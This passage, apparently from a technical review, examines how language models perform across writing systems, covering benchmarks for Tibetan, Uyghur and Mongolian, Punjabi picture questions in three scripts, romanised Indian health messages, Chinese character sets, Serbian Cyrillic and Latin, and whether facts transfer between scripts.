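| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.9 | 75.0 | 70.9 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0 | 72.0 | 65.9 | 27.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.3 | 63.7 | 57.5 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.6 | 63.6 | 48.9 | 20.7 |

As in CMiLBench, an OpenAI model did well in Uyghur but very poorly in Mongolian, while a Gemini model had no such drop. The two benchmarks overlap slightly because CMiLBench took some of its topic-sorting and translation items from existing datasets, including this one, but the overlap is too small to produce the same pattern in so many different tasks.

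The models in both benchmarks are old by the standards of late 2026. Those in CMiLBench date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released stronger ones, so the scores are a poor guide to the best current performance. Newer models do not always handle a script better, though. Gemini 2.0 Flash could read traditional Mongolian well, but GPT-5.1, released about a year later, could not, possibly because Google trained on more Mongolian text.

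Models read these languages better than they write them. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 85% of the Mongolian reading questions correctly. Its translations of articles from Mongolian into English scored 53 on a measure of overlap with a human translation, but its translations into Mongolian scored only 12. The measure compares strings of characters, so the inconsistent encoding of Mongolian may have made the score of 12 too low.

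Models also answer in the wrong script. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to write headlines for news articles, it switched to Cyrillic for 95% of the Kazakh articles and 36% of the Mongolian ones. It scored 40 when translating articles from Kazakh into English and 1.3 when translating from English into Kazakh. A Kazakh reader in Xinjiang who asks a question in Arabic letters could get a correct answer in Cyrillic, an alphabet they never learned.

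### Do Chinese companies do better with China's minority languages?

Wang and colleagues compared six open models from Chinese organisations with four from Western ones, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The Chinese models were better at Mandarin but no better at the minority languages, even though companies in China might be expected to have easier access to Tibetan or Uyghur text.

One of their measures was information parity, which compares how well a model predicts an English text and its translation:

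information parity = total prediction error on the English text ÷ total prediction error on the translation

If the total error is 100 for the English text and 250 for the Tibetan translation, the parity is 0.4. Because the measure adds up the error over the whole text, it is less sensitive than perplexity to how finely a tokenizer splits each script. Wang and colleagues calculated it for translations of about a thousand sentences. Across languages, the average scores of the Chinese and Western models correlated at 0.93, and at 0.99 on multiple-choice reading questions.

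Those high correlations are weak evidence about minority languages in particular, because both groups of models do well in French and badly in Tibetan, which is enough to produce a high correlation. It is more relevant that both groups had similarly low parity in Tibetan, Uyghur and Jingpho, a language of the China–Myanmar border. But most models scored close to chance on Tibetan reading questions, so the test was unlikely to detect a modest advantage for Chinese models.

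Among the larger models in CMiLBench, Qwen3-Max beat GPT-5.1 on Mongolian foundation tasks, 39 to 30, but lost to it in Tibetan and Uyghur. Gemini 3 Flash beat every Chinese model in all three languages. Access to local text has evidently not given Chinese companies a general lead.

Wang and colleagues suggest that developers concentrate on well-known international tests. Qwen2.5's developers reported results in Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Turkish but in none of China's minority languages. Government rules call for diverse training data but don't mention minority languages, and a law passed in 2026 promotes Mandarin in education and government. These facts fit the explanation, but Wang and colleagues did not interview developers, and they acknowledge that interviews are still needed.

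They also asked the models to name the language of 101 texts from MC². Most models recognised at least three-quarters of the Tibetan and Mongolian texts, but most could not identify Uyghur, and all did badly on Kazakh. This is almost the reverse of the order in the comprehension tests. A distinctive script helps a model identify a language, as it helps the classifiers used to build corpora, but does not help it understand the text.

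### Why these scores cannot show the effect of script

Mongolian in the traditional script has the lowest scores in both benchmarks. The script may not be the cause, because the three languages in CMiLBench also differ in several other ways.

| Language | Text in DCAD-2000 | Script shared with a large language | Related text a model could learn from | Average foundation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
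| Uyghur | 3.7 GB | Yes (Arabic) | Uzbek, Turkish | 46.9 |
| Tibetan | 3.4 GB | No | Little | 44.2 |
| Mongolian, traditional | 2.0 GB, mostly without a language label | No | Mongolian in Cyrillic | 31.7 |

Li and colleagues point out that scores rise with the amount of text a language has in two large corpora, and conclude that more training text directly improves performance. This is probably true, but three languages are weak evidence for it, because two unrelated rankings of three items match one time in six. Testing 14 models adds little, since all were tested on the same three languages. Public corpora also don't show what a commercial model was trained on.

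CMiLBench scores reading comprehension by how much a model's answer overlaps with a reference answer. The score may depend on how the software splits the text, especially in Tibetan, which does not mark word boundaries. Llama 3.1 70B slightly outscored Gemini 3 Flash on Tibetan reading comprehension, although it solved only 3% of the Tibetan mathematics problems and Gemini solved 62%. Without the reading task, Gemini's foundation average is almost the same in Tibetan (74.8) and Uyghur (74.7), which is written in Arabic letters. At least in the strongest model, having its own script evidently did not put Tibetan behind Uyghur.

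Elsewhere, too, a language's script does not reliably predict how well models handle it. In the reading test used by Wang and colleagues, accuracy was low in Burmese, Lao and Tibetan, but also in Jingpho, which uses Latin letters. It was not low in Thai, which is closely related to Lao and also has its own script, but has far more text online. In Somide's figures, GPT-4o did much better in Amharic than in Wolof written in Latin script.

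The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) proposes that the amount of text in a language explains how well models work in it. It compares the number of speakers of each language with the number of web addresses in that language. English has nearly half of all web addresses, while some languages of poorer countries have few despite hundreds of millions of speakers. The World Bank concludes that models are often not accurate enough in places where information is hardest to find. However, it did not test any models, and it counted text by language rather than by script.

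A larger study could include more languages and adjust statistically for the amount of text. It would still have trouble separating the effect of script from other factors, because languages with rare scripts also tend to have little text, few large related languages and poor tokenizers. A better design is to compare the same sentences in one language written in two scripts, as was already done to compare token premiums in Tamasheq.

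## Does changing only the script change what a model does?

Researchers can test the effect of script by asking a model the same question in two scripts of one language. If both versions have the same meaning, a difference in score cannot be due to one question being harder.

*One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) uses Serbian because it is well suited to testing whether script alone changes what a model does. Serbian speakers read and write both Cyrillic and Latin, and a simple program can convert one to the other, yet a tokenizer turns the two versions of a sentence into entirely different tokens. Mongolian would be much harder to test this way, because a converter's spelling mistakes would look like an effect of the script.

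Even a perfect test that gives a model the same content in two scripts can show that the script affects what the model does, but not why. A model learns each script from different text, so one that does badly in Shahmukhi, the Arabic-based script of Pakistani Punjabi, may have been trained on too little Shahmukhi text. To rule that out, researchers would have to train models on equal amounts of text in each script being compared.

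### Punjabi picture questions in three scripts

In *Not Truly Multilingual*, Singh, Pawar and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 375 of the 1,000 questions in PuMVR, a set of four-option Punjabi questions about pictures. The questions cover festivals, landmarks, everyday objects and visual analogies. Each is available in Gurmukhi (the script of Indian Punjab), in Shahmukhi and in Latin letters, which many Punjabis use online. The models saw one script at a time and had to copy out the right answer in that script. The team's other paper, *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'*, reports the same scores on the same 375 questions, so the two papers are one piece of evidence.

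Besides accuracy in each script, the researchers calculated a script consistency rate:

script consistency rate = questions answered correctly in all three scripts ÷ all questions

This rate can be much lower than any of the separate scores. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in each of three scripts. If it misses the same ten questions every time, its consistency rate is 90%. If it misses a different ten in each script, the rate is 70%. If its mistakes in each script are unrelated to its mistakes in the others, the expected rate is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The last column of the table gives this expected rate for six of the models.

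| Model | Gurmukhi | Shahmukhi | Latin | All three | Expected if mistakes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.9% | 88.5% | 92.3% | 85.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 86.7% | 86.9% | 78.1% | 68.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% | 84.8% | 85.8% | 77.1% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 83.5% | 79.4% | 80.3% | 54.7% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 62.1% | 45.9% | 60.3% | 27.5% | 17.2% |
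| Kimi-VL | 51.2% | 48.5% | 59.7% | 24.8% | 14.8% |

GPT-4o answered 341 questions correctly in Gurmukhi but got 48 of them wrong in Shahmukhi, Latin or both, leaving 293 correct in all three scripts. The scores of Qwen2-VL 72B, an open model from Alibaba, are the most misleading, because it scored about 80% in each script but answered barely more than half the questions correctly in all three.

Nearly all the models clearly beat the expected rate in the last column, as would happen if some questions are easy in any script. Qwen2-VL 72B beat it by only 1.4 points. Singh and colleagues suggest that this model was too accurate to have much room above its expected rate, but Gemini was more accurate in every script and still beat its own by 9 points. Missing answers may partly explain the small difference, because the accuracy scores leave out questions that received an empty reply, which affected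 Qwen2-VL 72B more than most models.

The consistency rate also depends on accuracy. A model that answers the same half of the questions correctly in every script is perfectly consistent, but its rate is only 50%. A fairer measure is how many of the questions a model got right in its weakest script it also got right in both other scripts. This share was 90% for GPT-4o (293 of 325) and 51% for Kimi-VL (93 of 182), so the weaker model is much less consistent by this measure too.

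Some inconsistency would appear even if the script stayed the same, because a small rewording can also change a model's answer. The researchers did not test rewordings within one script, so it is uncertain how much of the inconsistency is due to the script. This matters less for the differences in accuracy, since random errors should affect all three scripts about equally.

Across the ten models, accuracy averaged 76% in Gurmukhi, 74% in Latin and 69% in Shahmukhi. To check whether such differences could be chance, the researchers compared two scripts at a time, looking only at questions that a model got right in one and wrong in the other. If the script made no difference, about half of these questions would be right in each script. Between Gurmukhi and Shahmukhi, the split was too uneven to be chance in eight of the ten models.

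Shahmukhi's lower scores fit the available text, since DCAD-2000 has 30 times as much Punjabi in Gurmukhi as in Shahmukhi. The gap of 4 to 7 points in the commercial models is modest given that difference. Urdu text may have helped the models with Shahmukhi, because the two alphabets are close and there is far more text in Urdu. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the script from that of the training data or the tokenizer.

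### What the pictures and the reasoning steps changed

The models had difficulty with the writing rather than the pictures. Without the pictures, GPT-4o scored 74% in Gurmukhi, 70% in Shahmukhi and 62% in Latin script. Adding the pictures raised the Gurmukhi and Shahmukhi scores by 17 points each, so the gap between them did not change.

A picture can evidently make up for some of the difficulty that models have with Punjabi in Latin letters, although the researchers conclude that pictures do not close the gap between scripts. In their results, adding a picture raised the Latin score by 24.5 points, and the gap between Gurmukhi and Latin shrank from 12 points to 4 for GPT-4o and from 16 to 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.

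In a further test on 225 of the questions, Singh and colleagues told the models to reason through five steps before answering. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 20 points in Shahmukhi but barely changed in Gurmukhi, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell by 34 points in Gurmukhi but held steady in Shahmukhi. The researchers suggest that the script changes how a model reasons about the same picture.

A limit on reply length may be a simpler explanation. The paper lists a maximum of 128 tokens for all experiments, which is very short for five steps of reasoning in Punjabi. If the limit applied here, it would have cut off some replies before the answer, and more often in whichever script the model's tokenizer splits into the most tokens. The result is therefore weak evidence about reasoning.

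### When Latin letters are the disadvantage

In the Punjabi test, a non-Latin script had the lowest average. Health messages from India show the opposite pattern. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) used 3,153 WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and carers had sent to a non-profit organisation. The messages were in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. The senders had typed about four-fifths of the Hindi messages and nearly three-quarters of the Telugu ones in Latin letters.

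Each model had to label a message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to judge. The researchers scored the labels with weighted F1, which combines how many cases of each label a model finds with how often it is right when it uses that label. All the models did worst on romanised messages. The five strongest lost between 1 and 8 points on average compared with messages in the native script. Nepali had the most consistent losses, often more than 15 points and as many as 24, although the sample had only 87 romanised Nepali messages.

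Spelling is probably one reason. Hindi in Devanagari has a standard spelling, while people who type it in Latin letters spell by ear and shorten words. One woman asked what she should and shouldn't do in the eighth month of pregnancy, and typed *krna* for *karna* ("to do") and *ni* for *nahin* ("not"). GPT-4o labelled the message too vague to judge. It correctly labelled a similar Marathi question, written in Devanagari, as not an emergency.

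The four best models mistakenly called 25% of the non-urgent romanised messages too vague, compared with 13% of those in native scripts. The results for emergencies are less alarming. The models recognised 65% of romanised emergencies and 67% of those in native scripts, and they dismissed romanised emergencies as non-urgent less often (15% against 21%). But they called romanised emergencies too vague more often, which could still delay help.

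Different people wrote the romanised and native-script messages in these comparisons, perhaps about different problems, so content was not held fixed. Khullar and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. In the first, they took 453 prompts about possible emergencies from HealthBench, a mostly English test set, and had GPT-4o translate each one into the same six languages in both scripts. Five models scored on average 5.4 points lower on the romanised versions. If GPT-4o made more mistakes when writing in Latin letters, those would also count as an effect of script.

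In the second test, GPT-4o converted the real romanised messages into their native scripts.

| Weighted F1 on real messages | GPT-4o | Qwen3 80B |
|---|---|---|
| Sent in native script | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Sent in Latin letters | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Sent in Latin letters, then converted | 80.1 | 78.0 |

The second and third rows use the same messages, so differences in the medical problems cannot explain the improvement. Conversion removed essentially the whole gap, but it may also have corrected the spelling and filled in missing letters, so the test doesn't show how much of the harm comes from Latin letters and how much from informal spelling. Researchers could separate the two by putting the same messages into regular Latin spelling and testing them again.

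The models sometimes failed even when they seemed to understand the prompt. Khullar and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to judge from Qwen3 32B's written reasoning whether it had understood each HealthBench prompt. On prompts it had apparently understood in both scripts, Qwen3 still scored about 4 points lower in Latin letters. In Hindi, 92% of the mistakes on romanised prompts were wrong labels despite apparent understanding, while in Kannada about 70% were failures to understand.

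The paper estimates that the gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at this one organisation:

41 million people × 56% romanised × 8.6% loss ≈ 2 million

This figure assumes that everyone the organisation has reached since 2014 sends one message and that a language model sorts it. It also treats a loss in F1 as if it were a rise in the error rate. The study used past messages, and no model was sorting real patients, so the figure illustrates scale and is not a forecast.

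### Chinese, where both scripts have plenty of text

Lyu and colleagues asked 11 models to name things from their definitions. Ten gave significantly more correct answers in Simplified Chinese characters than in Traditional ones. The exception was Breeze, a model built for Taiwan. A shortage of text is a less obvious explanation for this gap in Chinese, because both scripts have large amounts of it.

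Unlike in the Punjabi task, the right answer here depends on the script, and a mainland word counts against a model in Traditional characters. Given a definition, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 named the wrong thing about equally often in both scripts. Their lower scores in Traditional characters came from using mainland words for the right thing.

Lyu and colleagues also tested several possible causes of most models' preference for Taiwanese names when choosing an employee:

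- **Popularity.** Matching the names by how common they are in each region left the preference largely unchanged. How often a name appears on the web also had little to do with how often most models chose it.
- **Gender.** Most models preferred men's names, but they still favoured Taiwanese names when the list had equal numbers of men's and women's names from each region.
- **Particular characters.** Models tended to choose surnames that they were more likely to produce anyway, and for most models these were more often Taiwanese surnames.
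- **Script.** The researchers offered three names, each in both scripts. Most models now preferred the Simplified version.

Only the last test changed the script alone, and it reversed the result. Lyu and colleagues partly attribute the preference for Taiwanese names to script, because tokenizers usually split Traditional characters into more tokens. But if models prefer Simplified characters when the name is the same, the script probably made them less likely to choose Taiwanese names, and something about the names themselves outweighed that effect. The test used three names, all typically women's, which is too few to settle the question.

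*Research on Graph-Retrieval Augmented Generation Based on Historical Text Knowledge Graphs* (2025) used the *Records of the Grand Historian*, a Chinese history about two thousand years old. A small model trained and tested on examples from it had an F1 of 0.55 in Simplified characters and 0.40 in Traditional ones. The text is too old for modern regional vocabulary to explain the difference, but the result comes from one model on one task.

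Newer evidence suggests that vocabulary usually matters more than the characters. *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,607 multiple-choice questions about local expressions. In Singapore and Malaysia, for instance, 踢球 ("kick a ball") can mean a cup of Milo, a chocolate drink. The models averaged 61% on questions from Taiwan, 58% on those from mainland China, 39% on those from Hong Kong and 32% on those from Singapore. Singapore shares the dominant script, Simplified characters, with mainland China, but this did little to help the models answer its questions. Those questions were not much harder for people, who scored 80% on them and 86% on the mainland ones.

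Zheng and colleagues also converted questions from one script to the other, which made little difference overall. Taiwanese questions became slightly easier in Simplified characters, while Hong Kong questions became substantially harder. Many of the Hong Kong questions are in written Cantonese, which normally appears in Traditional characters, so conversion may have produced text that was rare in the models' training data. The researchers used only open models of moderate size for this analysis, and larger models may perform better.

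### An earlier result from Serbian

An experiment on Serbian gives a clue to how a tokenizer can produce a gap between scripts. In *Synthetic Dataset Creation and Fine-Tuning of Transformer Models for Question Answering*, Cvetanović and Tadić (2024) translated about 87,000 English reading-comprehension questions into Serbian and made a Cyrillic and a Latin version of each. They trained three small models on each version, then tested each model on 1,190 other questions in the script it was trained on. An answer counted only if it matched the correct words exactly.

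| Model | Latin | Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|
| BERTić | 73.9% | 55.4% |
| Multilingual BERT | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| XLM-R | 67.6% | 67.2% |

BERTić, a model for Serbian and its closest relatives, was the best of the three in Latin and the worst in Cyrillic. All three models were trained on the same practice questions in both scripts, so the gap must come from the earlier stage, when they learned the language and acquired their tokenizers. Cvetanović and Tadić suspect that BERTić's 32,000-token vocabulary was too small to cover Cyrillic well. The two multilingual models have larger vocabularies and had also seen more Cyrillic text, because their training data included Russian. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two advantages, but in either case BERTić's greater knowledge of Serbian did not help it in Cyrillic, which it had learned poorly.

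These models are tiny by current standards, and an 18-point gap in Serbian would be surprising today. Smaller differences between the scripts persist inside newer models. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports that at a late stage of processing in Google's Gemma 3 12B, descriptions of what the model's internal features respond to failed a third more often in Cyrillic Serbian than in Latin.

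### Do stronger models treat scripts more equally?

Changing only the script usually changes a model's accuracy. In the Punjabi test, the difference between a model's best and worst script averaged 6 percentage points for the four commercial models and 11 for the six open ones. Some questions asked about writing inside a picture. When that writing was in Gurmukhi, Llama 3.2 11B's accuracy varied by 55 points depending on the script of the question. The commercial models varied by at most 20 points in nearly all such tests, and three of the four did not vary at all when the writing in the picture was in Latin letters.

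The gap between scripts looks worse when measured by mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 11.5% of the Shahmukhi questions wrong and 6.1% of the Gurmukhi ones, so a Shahmukhi reader would see nearly twice as many errors. Llama 3.2 11B got 54% and 38% wrong, or 1.4 times as many in Shahmukhi. Strong models get most easy questions right in every script, which limits how large the gap in percentage points can be, so a harder test might show a wider one.

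Stronger models also lost less on the Indian health messages. GPT-4o scored 2.6 points lower on romanised messages and Qwen3 80B scored 7.7 points lower, while small models generally lost more. Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, still lost nearly 7 points.

For models released in 2026, the evidence covers only one script. In *The Invisible Gap*, Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) asked four models to write 142 answers in each of romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada, or 426 per model. They counted an answer as a failure if it was empty, copied the English source, contained any native script or repeated itself endlessly.

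| Model | Failed answers out of 426 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54 |

The two strongest models rarely failed. Gemini, the oldest of the four, often slipped into native script, while Qwen tended to answer in English. Answers that passed could still read badly. Native speakers rated a selection of the answers out of 12, and GPT-5.5 averaged 10.7 to Claude's 9.3, mainly because Claude's answers sounded less natural. The results show that the best models can write romanised text reliably. Sharma and colleagues did not ask for the same answers in native script, however, so the results don't show whether the models write romanised text as well as Devanagari.

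Comparing a strong model with a weak one from the same year shows little about whether the gap between scripts is closing over time. Lyu and colleagues offer one comparison between generations of OpenAI's models. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the share of correct regional terms rose in Simplified characters and stayed about the same in Traditional ones, so the gap grew.

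## Does knowledge learned in one script reach another?

A model that learned about Albert Einstein from English text may not be able to answer a question about him in Tibetan. If facts carried over freely, the model would need only a small Tibetan corpus to learn the language, and could draw on English or Chinese text for most of its knowledge. If facts do not carry over, each one has to appear in Tibetan as well. Even free transfer could not supply local knowledge that nobody has written down in a larger language.

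### How a fact can cross, and where it can get lost

Suppose a model has learned from English text that Einstein died in Princeton, and someone asks in Persian where he died. The model has to connect the Persian spelling of the name, اینشتین, with what it learned about "Einstein", find the place, and write "Princeton" in Persian letters.

Recognizing a name learned from English text takes almost no extra learning in Spanish or Indonesian, because both languages spell the name as English does and usually share its tokens. In Persian, the model has to learn the link between the two spellings from its training text. This is easy for a famous name, but an obscure one may appear too rarely or have no settled spelling in Persian script.

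A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which revises the numerical values from the one before. The middle layers seem to represent concepts in a form that many languages share, while the last layers turn them into words of one language. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which a model had the right answer in its middle layers but failed to produce it in the language of the question.

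One test put the same four-option questions to models in 12 languages. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 54% in nine widely used languages and 42% in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili, but it answered only 5.3% of the questions correctly in all 12. That share would have been about 0.03% if getting a question right in one language were unrelated to getting it right in another, though part of the difference comes from questions that are easy in every language. Training the model to give matching answers across languages raised the share to 11.8%, but made almost no difference when the model had to write an answer without seeing any options.

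Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, studied the last step by reading the token each layer would produce if processing stopped there. When Llama 2 13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, pieces of its Latin spelling, *kaduva*, appeared in the later layers before the Devanagari letters did. Four newer models also produced Latin pieces before producing other scripts. From the early layers, the researchers could barely tell whether a Hindi sentence was in Devanagari or Latin letters, but from the late layers they could tell almost perfectly.

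The choice of script also seems to depend on a small part of the model. Gurgurov and colleagues copied the values of five attention heads, components that pass information between tokens, from a run on Devanagari text into a run on romanised Hindi, and this switched the output of Llama 3.1 8B to Devanagari every time. If choosing a script is a separate late step, a model could find the right answer and still write it in the wrong script, as GPT-4o mini did with its Cyrillic headlines for Kazakh readers in China. However, most of these tests used languages with plenty of text, such as Hindi, Arabic and Russian.

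### Is the barrier the script or the language?

In March 2026, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn tried to separate the effect of script from that of language, using two sets of questions about local knowledge. One, *ECLeKTic* (Goldman and Shaham, 2025), draws on Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. Goldman and Shaham give the example of a traveller in eastern Java who wants to know more about the Sarwadharma inscription, an ancient artifact found nearby. The other, MultiLoKo, covers 31 languages.

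Bandarkar and colleagues gave the questions to five open reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They then used a regression to estimate how the chance of a correct answer depended on several things at once:

- whether the question was in the same script as the source of the fact
- whether it was in the same language, or one from the same family
- how well the model did on a reading test in the language of the question
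- which model was answering, and which language the fact came from

The source language is also a rough proxy for region, which matters because some countries' questions may be harder than others'. The regression can separate the effects of script and language family because languages often share one but not the other. Spanish and Indonesian use the same script but belong to different families, while Hindi and English are in the same family but use different scripts.

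Accuracy was 12.1 percentage points lower on ECLeKTic and 13.3 points lower on MultiLoKo when the scripts differed. Sharing a language or a language family made no significant difference once the regression controlled for script. Because these drops are in percentage points, the proportional loss is larger. A model with a 50% chance of answering correctly in the same script would have about a 37% chance in another, or about a quarter fewer correct answers.

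The proportion is similar in the unadjusted scores. Wizwand's *Multilingual Question Answering on MultiLoKo 31 languages (test)* (2026) lists Qwen3 30B at 28.0% when the scripts matched and 21.1% when they didn't. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 27.3% and 21.6%.

Bandarkar and colleagues then started each model's reasoning with the name of the main person or thing in its original language. This helped more on questions that crossed scripts, so the models must sometimes have stored the fact but failed to connect it with the name. The way names were transliterated in the questions may be partly responsible. The researchers acknowledge that a rare name may have no agreed spelling in another script, and supplying the original would also correct a translator's bad transliteration. A person typing a foreign name in Amharic or Tibetan would have the same difficulty choosing a spelling.

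They also tried to teach two models to work out such names for themselves. The training examples, 599 for GPT-OSS and 387 for Qwen3, contained reasoning about what an unfamiliar spelling might stand for. One example has a Hungarian question about "Dzeelda", which the reasoning identifies as the video game Zelda. The examples were meant to teach this habit rather than new facts.

| MultiLoKo score | Different script, before | Different script, after | Same script, before | Same script, after |
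|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21.6 | 22.3 | 27.3 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 21.1 | 21.7 | 28.0 | 28.2 |

The gap between scripts shrank from 5.7 points to 5.1 for GPT-OSS and from 6.9 to 6.5 for Qwen3, so the training closed about a tenth of the gap at best. Changes this small could be partly due to chance. The researchers think reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, would work better, but they lacked the computing power to try it.

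*Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports an apparently contrary result. It measured how training on Arabic changed performance in other languages, and those with scripts closer in type to Arabic gained no more than the rest. Hebrew, for instance, which is also written from right to left and leaves out most vowels, had no special advantage. But Hebrew and Arabic share no letters, so the comparison shows only that a similar kind of alphabet doesn't help. The study also measured skill at a task rather than knowledge of facts.

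Skills do not always carry over between scripts either. In *1,729 vs. 1729*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues found that models were much less accurate at the same sums when the numbers were written in underrepresented scripts. In the Punjabi picture test, Singh and colleagues found that examples in one script helped the strongest models almost as much in another, but helped Llama 3.2 11B only about two-thirds as much.

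### Recognising the same person in other letters

If names are the main obstacle, it helps to test them alone. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked models whether two names, such as a stage name and a birth name, belonged to the same person. They used 601 correct pairs written in both Devanagari and Latin script, 374 of which were also written in Malayalam script. For each correct pair, they added a false one by matching the person with someone similar, such as Lady Gaga with Reese Witherspoon.

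When asked in Malayalam, Qwen2.5 7B recognised 48.8% of the true pairs with names in Latin script and 5.3% with names in Malayalam script. It rejected nearly all the false pairs in both scripts. Its scores for the individual pairs do not support the conclusion that it had almost no knowledge of the people when their names were in Malayalam script.

The model gives each pair a score, which is higher when "yes" is more probable than "no", and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. Suppose two true pairs score −1 and −2 and two false pairs score −5 and −6. The model answers "no" to all four, so it misses both true pairs even though it ranked them above the false ones. Moving the threshold from zero to −3 would make every answer right.

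AUROC measures this ranking without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true pair scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Qwen's AUROC was 0.990 with names in Latin script and 0.925 with names in Malayalam script, a difference of only 0.065. When the same people's names were in Devanagari and the questions were in Marathi, the accuracy gap was 30.6 points and the AUROC gap was 0.045.

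Most of the accuracy gap therefore comes from a threshold that suits Latin names but is far too strict for the others. The difference in ranking still matters, because the chance of scoring a false pair above a true one rises from 1% to 7.5%.

Gopal and colleagues tested a different threshold on 120 people, with names in Devanagari and questions in Marathi. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on true pairs and on false ones, was 52.5% with the original threshold and 87.9% with one chosen using other names. The share of true pairs that the model recognised rose from 6% to 81%, while the share of false pairs it wrongly accepted rose from 1% to 5%.

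For comparison, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal values, on Latin names only. It reached 93.3% on the Devanagari names, so the model must represent matching names in a similar way in both scripts. Moving the threshold closed most of the distance to the probe:

(87.9 − 52.5) ÷ (93.3 − 52.5) ≈ 87%

A probe can rank true pairs well even if the model has no information about who the people are, because true pairs often look alike. A program that compared only spelling and tokens also reached 93.3%. When the researchers chose false pairs with more similar names, the probe scored 90.8% and the spelling program 79.6%, so the model's internal values hold some information beyond spelling and tokens.

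Other models made different mistakes. The table shows accuracy with questions in English.

| Model | True pairs, Devanagari | True pairs, Latin | False pairs, Devanagari | False pairs, Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.2% | 56.3% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 27.7% | 68.1% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.9% | 67.8% | 85.3% | 93.7% |
| Sarvam-M 24B | 82.7% | 87.6% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
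| Gemma 2 2B | 97.3% | 98.1% | 21.7% | 41.5% |

Gemma accepted most pairs, whether true or false, so it would need a stricter threshold, while Qwen needs a looser one. Sarvam-M, which its developers adapted to Indian languages, had a small gap between scripts and did well on both true and false pairs.

With English questions, Qwen recognised 66.0% of true pairs when the first name was in Latin letters and the second in Devanagari, more than when both were in Latin, so mixing the scripts was not the problem. The number of tokens does not fully explain the gap either. Automatic romanisation cut the average name from 16.5 tokens to between 8 and 10 without reliably improving the answers, while the usual Latin spellings did improve them. The automatic versions matched the usual spelling less than 5% of the time, so Latin letters apparently help only when the spelling is one that appeared in Qwen's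 training data.

### Removing facts from Persian text

None of these studies controlled the models' training data, so a model that answers a question in Persian may have learned the fact from Persian text, with no transfer. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) ruled this out by deleting facts from the training data.

Researchers started with a small English model of 572 million parameters and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They trained several copies of the model on different versions of the Persian text. The test covered 500 facts, such as where Einstein died, each with one right answer and four plausible wrong ones.

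| Persian text used for training | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Everything | 46.6% |
| Without sentences naming both the subject and the answer | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4% |
| Without a similar amount of other text | 47.2% |

Removing unrelated text did no harm, so the drop to 32.4% comes from the missing facts. The model with no Persian training provides a baseline for guessing. Training on the full Persian text raised the score 20.6 points above that baseline, but training on text that never named the subject raised it only 6.4 points, even though the model still had about 55 billion tokens from which to learn the language. The 3.4 GB Tibetan corpus in DCAD-2000 would supply only 3.4 billion tokens even if every byte were a token.

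Among facts that this model answered correctly in English, it got 39.9% right in Persian. Among those it got wrong in English, it still got 24.4% right, mostly by guessing. If it guessed equally well on facts that had not carried over, the share t that did carry over would be:

t + (1 − t) × 0.244 = 0.399, so t ≈ 0.2

By this rough estimate, about a fifth of what the model knew in English was available in Persian.

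Knowledge transferred better for subjects that were common in the English text. In Persian, the model scored near guessing level on subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in English, and about 50% on those that appeared over a million times. With the full Persian text, its score on the most common subjects was 82%. People and places from the Persian-speaking world appeared a median of 284 times in English, compared with 196,000 for other subjects, and the model had hardly learned facts about them even in English. The same would probably be true of a minority community's own history.

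When Oji and colleagues replaced the deleted sentences with neutral ones that included the subject's name but none of the facts, accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. They suggest that the model may have formed a separate representation of the person in Persian that contained none of the facts, or that the repetitive sentences made the model worse.

English and Persian are different languages with different scripts, so the experiment cannot show how much of the loss comes from the script. Repeating it with Persian in Latin script would help separate the two effects. Oji and colleagues propose adding transliterated text to the training data. The model was also very small, and larger ones may transfer more. However, the five models Bandarkar and colleagues tested had at least 30 billion parameters and still did worse across scripts.

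### Shared features in Serbian

The most encouraging evidence comes from *One Language, Two Scripts*, which used sparse autoencoders to compare how Google's Gemma 3 models process Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic letters. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's internal values as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, so if two texts activate the same features, the model probably represents their meanings similarly.

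The study used 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, and measured overlap as follows:

overlap = features active for both texts ÷ features active for at least one

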